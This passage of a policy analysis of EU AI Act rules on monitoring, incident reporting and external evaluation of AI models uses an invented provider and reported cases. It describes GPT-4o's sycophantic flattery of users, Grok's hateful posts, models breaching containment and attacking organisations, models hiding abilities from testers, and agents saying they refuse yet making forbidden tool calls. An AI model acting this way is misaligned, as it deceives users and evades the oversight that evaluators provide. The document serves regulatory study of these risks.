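The deadlines run from the moment the provider learns of its model's involvement, so a provider that monitors poorly can report much later without missing a deadline. In Brenholt's first scenario, the hospitals would know at once that someone had locked their records. Brenholt might not learn for weeks that the criminals had used its agent, and by then it might have deleted the relevant sessions. According to a recital, one reason to keep records beforehand is that such information is often scattered or lost by the time a provider hears of an incident. Keeping records conflicts with the privacy argument for deleting conversations quickly. One compromise is to delete ordinary sessions early and keep flagged ones for longer.

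The law is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes. The article reports that in September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. There is similar uncertainty about incidents during testing. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

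### GPT-4o in April 2025

Two product failures in 2025, both before the Code's duties began on 2 August, show what monitoring can add to pre-release testing.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

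Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like it.

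OpenAI discovered the problem by monitoring early use, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the quantitative test results are good.

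If GPT-4o counts as a model with systemic risk, Measure 7.6 would probably now require OpenAI to update the Model Report for this change. The change involved new post-training and materially altered a propensity, so it fits the second example well. The strongest link to a specified risk is harmful manipulation, because a model that reinforces people's emotions over long conversations could become better at influencing them. OpenAI would have had to complete the update before release, but a company in its position might not have done so, because OpenAI expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and its tests gave it little reason to think otherwise. A provider that doesn't notice a problem can therefore also miss its duty to update the report. Treating every new round of post-training as potentially material would reduce this danger but require more assessments. OpenAI had released five major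 updates to GPT-4o in less than a year.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced this to an update of the software that prepares the model's input; the model itself had not changed. The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

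xAI's account, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, describes two rounds of testing for each new version of the model. The company first tests the model alone, then connects it to the X account and tests the whole product with its system prompt and tools. This is good practice, but the failure came from a later software update, and xAI mentions no test that checked the final prompt after that update.

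Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. They removed instructions one by one to find the harmful ones, and switched off the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. xAI then deleted the harmful instructions, tested the product on simulations of the posts that had caused trouble, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. No other service that used a Grok model was affected, so tests of the model through the API would not have found the problem.

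xAI's explanation may not be fully reliable. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points out that a few days earlier xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek also thinks the model's training probably played a part. According to CNBC Africa, xAI had already promised in May 2025 to review changes to the system prompt and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. But a review of the prompt's text might not catch software that later adds other text to it.

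Content on the internet can change how a product behaves. xAI found that when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A test before the joke spread could not have revealed this problem. xAI said it changed the prompts to prevent it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

It is less clear whether Measure 7.6 would require an update in the Grok case. xAI did not deliberately change the model, so the duty to finish the update before release probably would not apply. Hateful posts are also not one of the four specified risks, and weaker models can write them. But xAI's 2026 framework lists system prompts among the safeguards that enforce its refusal policy. If a software fault can add instructions unnoticed, it could also weaken an instruction that xAI relies on to stop the model from helping with weapons. That possibility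 is a good reason to update the report, because xAI's test results may no longer describe the product in use.

### Claude Code in 2026

A less dramatic case happened after the Code's duties had begun. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's account attributes this to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
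- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt, and removed them four days later.

The changes did not affect the API or the model's weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reports. An evaluator testing the same models through the API would therefore have missed all three.

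Anthropic had tested the changes, but code reviews, automated tests and use by employees missed the deletion fault, partly because it appeared only after a long pause. The new length limits passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later used a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one of them. The company says users' reports allowed it to find the problems, but those reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints at first, and finding the cause of the deletion fault took more than a week.

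Users noticed the Grok posts within hours because the posts were public and shocking. A slight decline in code quality is much harder to notice, which is worrying given Brenholt's scenario, where many banks' payment software contains the same subtle fault. To avoid depending on complaints, Brenholt could regularly run a fixed set of tasks, including sessions with long pauses, through the exact version of the agent that customers use.

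These changes probably did not require an update to the Model Report, because they made the model less capable and there is no sign that they weakened its safeguards. The correction might have required one, because Anthropic raised the default amount of thinking for Claude Opus 4.7 to a level above "high", and Measure 7.6 names an increase in computing power at inference as a possible reason for an update. The new default matters little for deliberate misuse if attackers could already choose that level themselves, but it matters more for accidental harm because most users keep the default.

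## External evaluators and the AI Office's own checks

Brenholt has so far checked its own work. The Code also requires tests by external evaluators, and the EU AI Act lets the AI Office run its own tests of the model.

### When a provider needs outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, Signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. These tests are part of the full assessment, so they take place before release. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so Brenholt needs evaluators who understand hacking to test for cyber offence and evaluators who understand persuasion to test for harmful manipulation. One organisation may not have both skills.

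A Signatory needs no external evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for that risk. The second is when the Signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it found. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

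The appendix sets no minimum for this allowance, so it may be small in practice. In the invented example, Brenholt's agent with vetted customers added 0.02 successful attacks a year, or 0.06 with a threefold safety margin, against a limit of 0.1. If Brenholt raised the margin to four because it found no evaluators, the agent would still pass at 0.08. Only a margin above five would stop the release. A provider whose estimate is well below its limit therefore loses little if its search fails. The AI Office should ask what terms the provider offered, because few good evaluators would accept three days of access and a ban on publishing.

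### Who counts as qualified and independent

External evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They also need proper information security and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the chapter defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the Signatory's control when it reaches its conclusions.

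This definition is hard to apply to paid evaluators because the glossary gives no threshold for financial dependence. An evaluator that earned 2% of its income from Brenholt would lose little by writing a critical report, but one that earned 60% could go out of business.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts responded positively overall but raised concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its position may change as the field develops.

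Scores would make evaluators easier to compare, but each criterion needs its own minimum score, and the scores shouldn't be added up. Otherwise, an evaluator with outstanding technical skills could get a good total despite having a large contract from Brenholt.

### Access before and after release

Before release, external evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as internal teams. Signatories may run background checks on people who could reach unreleased model parameters. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, because a provider that saw the test questions could adjust its filter to them. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

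After release, Measure 3.5 requires the Signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe. They get the version on the market that is most capable in relation to the risk in question and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, along with the written reasoning of both where it is available. The Signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

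The word "adequate" is vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels to make it more concrete, each combining a degree of access to the model with an amount of information about it. The conclusions in the table follow from the techniques that each level allows.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude | When it might be suitable |
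|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | That a dangerous ability exists, if they find it; much less if they do not | Minor updates; new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible answers; substantial information | How strong an ability is and where safeguards are weak, with more confidence | Significant jumps in capability |
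| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal workings, including fine-tuning; comprehensive information | What the model could probably do at most, including abilities that prompts alone do not bring out | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the results |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer with a probability of 0.1%. An evaluator who sees only answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the second level, an evaluator also sees the probabilities and can read the 0.1% from a single attempt. The advantage is smaller for a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of words and on how the tools respond.

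With the third level, evaluators can fine-tune the model to check whether it is withholding an ability. They can also suppress the internal signals it uses to recognise a test.

Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the glossary's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. On this reading, the first level is sometimes enough, and they would use it mainly for minor updates and low-risk models. Many of those probably qualify for the similarly safe exemption anyway. But external evaluators work under Appendix 3, which requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and the researchers place only the second level at the state of the art. The second level therefore looks like the minimum for models that need an external evaluation before release.

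Providers have reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. Answer probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack, and one who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. Evaluators can also use an interface that exposes some of a model's internal data but not its weights.

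Actual access has often been much poorer. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example.

### Whether evaluators get the model or the product

External evaluators usually get an interface to the model rather than its weights or the finished product. As in a provider's own tests, the safeguards may be on or off. The outside testers of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, attacked it while its cyber safeguards were on. Evaluators who get no access before release have to use the commercial product, where filters may hide dangerous abilities and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests.

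Charnock and colleagues treat the deployment configuration as information that evaluators may receive about a model. This is reasonable for a framework on dangerous capabilities, but Appendix 3 of the Code requires external evaluations, like internal ones, to match the expected use context. Brenholt should therefore give its external evaluators both the helpful-only version of the coding agent and the version customers use, with the same tools, system prompt and filters.

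The evaluators have no right to test the airline's assistant. Brenholt could ask the airline for permission or build an imitation, but with an imitation the evaluators would depend on Brenholt's description of a product it may know little about.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* uses the term for extended assessments of systemic risks in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

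The proposed topics include access that goes beyond ordinary testing. Evaluators might see models that the company uses only internally, training data, monitoring systems, logs of internal use and incident records, and might hear in advance about new training methods. The call also covers whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and who should settle disputes about its scope.

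When external evaluators assess a product, its monitoring systems and incident records may be the most valuable things for them to access. Brenholt assumes that it detects half of all attempted attacks through its coding agent. An evaluator who spends months in the company could check this by staging attacks and seeing how many its staff notice, which would not be possible with a week of API access.

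Long contact with a company's staff may also make evaluators less critical. The AI Office suggests discussing cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators as safeguards. It also asks when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate if the missing material affects its conclusions. Such a note would help readers, because a redacted report could otherwise look more reassuring than the full one.

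The Code does not currently require embedded evaluations. But its standards follow the state of the art, so if leading companies adopted them, the AI Office could start to expect embedded evaluations without any change to the text.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose AI model after consulting the AI Board, rather than rely on evaluators chosen by the provider. It may do this to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground applies in particular after an alert from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026. The power covers every provider, including those that have not signed the Code.

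This power matters because voluntary access can be slow. The EU waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the full text, which covers three main subjects:

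- **Technical access.** The Commission's decision must specify the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for an API, source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and any access that the provider's employees have. The provider must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.
- **Choice of experts.** The Commission can hire experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier work for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert, with reasons.
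- **Procedure.** The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. Once it has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

The rule on contracts does not automatically exclude anyone. This is sensible because many of the best evaluators have recently worked for a large AI company, and banning them outright could leave the Commission with few experts.

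The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This would prevent Brenholt from learning the test questions from its logs. But Brenholt also closes accounts after ten flagged requests, and that safeguard may not work without logs. To test it too, the Commission would need a second round with logging on.

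### How far the power reaches into products

Article 92 applies to models, and the Commission sends its access request to the model's provider, but the implementing regulation extends to some of what surrounds the model. Access to the hosting infrastructure would probably include the filters on Brenholt's servers. The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify "the system state" during an interaction with the model. The regulation does not define this phrase, but it could cover the tools and memory the model is using at that moment.

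The regulation gives the Commission no access to the airline's chat window or booking database. Experts with the weights could build a copy of the airline's assistant, though they would need the airline's help to make the copy accurate. For Brenholt's own chat assistant and coding agent, the AI Office can generally use its separate powers over AI systems under Article 75.

As a downstream provider, the airline can also bring its own evidence by complaining to the AI Office about an infringement by Brenholt. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later plans to close them without a decision on a fine or similar measure, it must first let the airline give its views. This is one of the few formal ways for knowledge about a product to reach the people who evaluate the model.

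### Staff for the checks

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament before the enforcement powers began. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

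The chairs who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the team that implements the Act. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment, citing the UK's AI Security Institute as an example. With about 40 people to review Model Reports, follow incidents and prepare requests for information, the unit could probably carry out only a few thorough evaluations at once. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

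Other EU bodies can help, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are also testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. The EU can test downloadable models without their providers' cooperation, so it can gain experience with them before it asks a company for its weights.

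### The first enforcement test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing that summer and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, involving a Gemini model and three companies.

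These cases show why testing only the model can miss a risk. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the OpenAI incident, and in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The first two are properties of the model, while the third depends on its surroundings. Another panel member, Qinghua Lu, calls for assurance that covers both the model and its surroundings.

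The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in late August, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered three subjects:

- protection of the models against theft by people or by AI
- access for external evaluators, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside
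- monitoring of how people use a model after release

Virkkunen did not name the companies that received these requests.

More specific questions followed in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Scientific Panel contributed to the new requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

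Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds those replies insufficient too, it could order an evaluation under Article 92. The maximum fine for an infringement is 3% of a company's annual turnover.

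### Whether the Act covers testing

Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt that the rules apply to these incidents, because they happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market.

The text of the EU AI Act gives these lawyers a strong case. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an escape puts an agent into service (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*,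 2026).

The same article quotes an unnamed Commission official who takes a different view. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but the exemption ends when a company supplies a model or puts it into service, and a company whose model escapes has done neither in the ordinary sense. Under Article 2(8), the exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An accidental escape is unlikely to count as such testing, even if the agent gets into another company's servers, because the Act defines the term as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose.

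The duty to assess risk gives the Commission a better argument. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Code's first recital refers to a model's entire life, including development before release, and the trigger points for light evaluations may depend on the stage of development or the amount of training compute. Appendix 4.4 calls for isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

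OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so they can hardly claim that risks during development were not their responsibility. But a voluntary code cannot remove a legal exemption, so a company could admit breaking a commitment in the Code and still deny that it infringed the Act.

The two sets of provisions are consistent if the duty to assess development risks becomes enforceable once the company releases the model. The AI Office could then examine how the company tested and contained the model before release, even though it could not have intervened at the time. The glossary supports this reading because it treats versions with and without safeguards as the same model. If a version without safeguards escaped and the company later sold one with safeguards, the escape would be evidence about the model on sale.

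The AI Office can also avoid much of the dispute by concentrating on models already on the market. A serious incident with a similar model can be a reason to update a Model Report, so the AI Office can ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic reconsidered the risks of the products they were selling at the time. The October question about changes to their risk assessment fits this approach. The approach would not help with a model that a company uses internally and never releases. For such a model, the Commission would have to rely on its weaker argument about effects on the market.

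## What a Model Report can show about a deployed product

Suppose an IT company uses Brenholt's API to build an agent that maintains hospital servers. The agent installs updates, reads error logs and runs commands with an administrator's password. The company tells hospitals that the agent is safe because Brenholt has assessed the underlying model. An official at the AI Office has Brenholt's Model Report and wants to know whether it supports that statement. (The product and all figures about it are invented.)

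"Safe" could mean at least four things here. The table shows where the official would look for evidence on each. Point numbers follow the European Commission's English PDF.

| Claim about the maintenance agent | Most relevant parts of the Model Report |
|---|---|
| It cannot find and exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software | Test results and elicitation methods: Measure 7.3(1)(e) |
| It rarely runs a destructive command that nobody asked for | Scores by version and test setting: 7.3(1)(e); sample outputs: 7.3(1)(f) |
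| Its safeguards stop criminals from misusing it | Safeguards and their limitations: 7.3(2); differences between versions: 7.1(3) |
| Its effects on hospitals across the EU are small | Risk estimates: 7.3(1)(d); assumptions about use: 7.3(1)(b) |

A Model Report concerns systemic risks, so it may contain nothing about ordinary faults, such as an update that fails overnight. The hospitals need the IT company's own tests for those faults.

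### What the product cannot do

Tests of a model best support claims about what a product cannot do. Suppose testers gave the helpful-only model good tools, plenty of computing power and many attempts, and it still never found an unknown flaw. A product with the same model, fewer tools and more safeguards should fail too. To draw this conclusion, the official only needs to know that the product has nothing the testers lacked.

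The other three claims have no such shortcut, because a product with weaker tools than the tested setup may still make more mistakes, have worse safeguards or reach far more people.

Even so, the argument assumes that the testers came close to the model's real limit. Nobody can prove this, because another scaffold may raise the score sharply, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The argument also assumes that the tasks cover the ability in question. A model that cannot break into a web browser may still be able to break into the much older software on a hospital scanner.

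The remaining premise is that the product adds nothing important to what the testers provided. It can fail in several ways:

- **Tools and permissions.** Brenholt tested whether the model could break into a server. The maintenance agent already has the administrator's password, so it can do the same damage without that skill.
- **Data.** The IT company may let the agent read a list of known weaknesses in its clients' networks.
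- **Fine-tuning.** Training the model on years of repair records may teach it things about hospital systems that it did not know during the tests.
- **Other models.** Outside testers of Claude Fable 5.1 obtained complete working exploits only when they combined it with a second model.

If the product has such an addition, the claim may still be true, but the Model Report no longer supports it. Someone has to repeat the relevant tests with the addition in place. For the password, this would mean testing how the agent behaves with access it already has, more than how skilled it is.

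For the most advanced models, however, providers often cannot make this claim. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so an honest report on that model could not conclude that a well-equipped product lacks this ability. The case for such a product has to rest on the model's behaviour and its safeguards, and model tests provide weaker evidence about both.

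### How often the product fails

To estimate a product's failure rate from test results, the official has to assume that the graders counted failures correctly, that the model behaved as it does in real use, and that the tests contained the same mix of tasks as the product. The last assumption is the easiest to check, and the estimate can change substantially if it is wrong.

Suppose Brenholt's model takes a harmful action in 0.01% of chats and 1% of agent tasks. The overall rate is:

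share of chats × failure rate in chats + share of agent tasks × failure rate in agent tasks

| | Chats | Agent tasks | Calculation | Overall rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brenholt's tests | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% | 0.109% | 1,090 |
| A product used mainly as an agent | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.01% + 0.8 × 1% | 0.802% | 8,020 |

The product fails more than seven times as often as the tests suggest, although the model is the same. A product used only for agent tasks, like the maintenance agent, would have a failure rate of 1%.

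If the Model Report gives only the average of 0.109%, the official cannot correct for the mix of chats and agent tasks. The average would be the same if the model failed in 0.121% of chats and never in agent tasks, and the mainly agentic product's failure rate would then be 0.024%. If all the failures came from agent tasks, the product's failure rate would be 0.872%, 36 times as high. Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires the report to compare scores across evaluation settings, so the official has good grounds to ask for separate rates.

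Separate rates solve the problem only if each rate also holds for the deployed product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a law article on how the EU AI Act handles agents, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A table like the one above would count both deployments as "agent tasks", and even as the same task. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how much an agent's performance can depend on who uses the product.

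### One model in chat and with tools

The hundredfold gap between chats and agent tasks is invented, but several studies have found large differences between the same model with and without tools. Most of these studies measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, so they concern safeguards as well as failure rates.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early result from Kumar and colleagues, who tested a browser agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals after people had rewritten the prompts, although it refused the same requests in chat.

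The clearest recent comparison is in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, under five conditions. The conditions differed only in the instructions around the request and in whether the model could see suitable tools. The table shows how often five of the models refused under four of the conditions.

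| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell for all eight models between chat and tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Agent instructions alone made little difference. Much of the drop occurred once the researchers made the tools visible to the models, even when they had told the models to answer in words.

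Chat scores were also a poor guide to which model would be safer with tools. Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in chat, but far less often when told to act. An official who had only the chat scores would have picked the wrong model for the maintenance agent.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect the harm clearly in the models' internal activity, so the models had not simply failed to notice it. With tools, however, they needed a much stronger signal before they refused. The comparison is limited because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could and scored the two settings differently, using an AI judge for chat and a check for the relevant tool calls when the models acted. Neither limitation is likely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

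In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they added the parts of the agent's input one at a time and measured how well an internal signal for refusal, taken from chats, still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.93 in chat and fell to 0.74 once the input included descriptions of the tools.

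The format of these descriptions mattered more than their content. Developers normally write them in a structured format that software can read. The score recovered to 0.89 when the researchers rewrote the same information as plain text, but reached only 0.78 when they kept the structure and replaced the words with nonsense. They also built a safeguard that judges each request using the plain-text descriptions and lets the agent act only if the request seems safe. Across four models, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6%.

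This is a problem for anyone who relies on a Model Report, because the product's developer writes the tool descriptions. The IT company could weaken the model's refusals just by connecting more tools in the usual way, and both it and Brenholt might miss the change.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether requests that a model refuses in chat lead to unsafe actions when the model has tools. The study used 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each written in a chat version and two versions with tools. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. The tool versions named specific tools, so their wording may explain part of the difference from the chat results.

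Command R 7B, the model with the lowest failure rate, used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. Its low rate therefore reflects infrequent tool use rather than safer handling of requests. If a later version used tools more readily, which most customers would regard as an improvement, its failure rate could rise sharply.

Commercial models have the problem too. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs with simulated tools. All six sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised. The wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

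They also tried software that blocks forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted the calls just as often. Such a block can therefore make a product safer without changing the model's propensity to attempt forbidden calls.

In most of the fields tested, any call to a tool with sensitive data counted as forbidden, which is a strict standard. The commercial models are about a year old, and the open ones are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the gap between chat and agents may be narrower now. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of harmful requests to coding and computer-use agents separately from those in chat, which is the right response to this research. Without separate results, an official should not assume that a refusal rate from chat applies to an agent.

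### Whether the safeguards hold

A claim that safeguards hold depends on more assumptions than a claim about capability. The product must have the safeguards that Brenholt tested, at the same settings, and the testers must have been about as skilled and persistent as real attackers. If the claim relies on several safeguards together, someone must have measured how often they fail together on the same request.

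One successful attack on the product's exact configuration shows that its safeguards can fail, but safeguards that have resisted a hundred attacks still might not stop other attackers.

The assumption that safeguards match often fails because developers fix problems in one product first. Anthropic largely dealt with weaknesses in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 talked about self-harm by updating the claude.ai system prompt, as it did with Fable 5.1, while it worked on a training fix for later models.

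To assess the maintenance agent, the official should therefore start with the report's comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. If the two levels of risk differ greatly, the official needs to know which safeguards account for the difference and whether the IT company's agent has them.

### Misuse that looks harmless

Even a safeguard that catches every recognisably harmful request may not prevent misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known version of this argument. It argues that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety without specifying the context in which people use the model.

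Phishing is the main example. A phishing email often looks like any other work email, with a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. Making a model refuse all phishing would require making it refuse to write emails. Disinformation has the same problem, because someone can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

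They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They would use adversarial testing mainly to give early warning of what attackers can do. They would have outsiders lead it, because a developer has little incentive to discover misuse that it cannot prevent.

The argument is right about many of the claims a Model Report might include. Brenholt could truthfully report that its filter blocks 99.9% of openly harmful requests. But the filter would hardly affect the criminals in its first scenario, who don't need a jailbreak because they divide their work into tasks that each look harmless.

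But the argument is weaker for agents than for the models of early 2024, which mostly wrote text. An agent breaking into a hospital can draw on the commands it runs, the network it enters and the files it finds. A false story about authorised testing may still work, but the agent has much more evidence than a model that writes one email. The provider can also review an account's requests together, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider far easier than judging each request alone.

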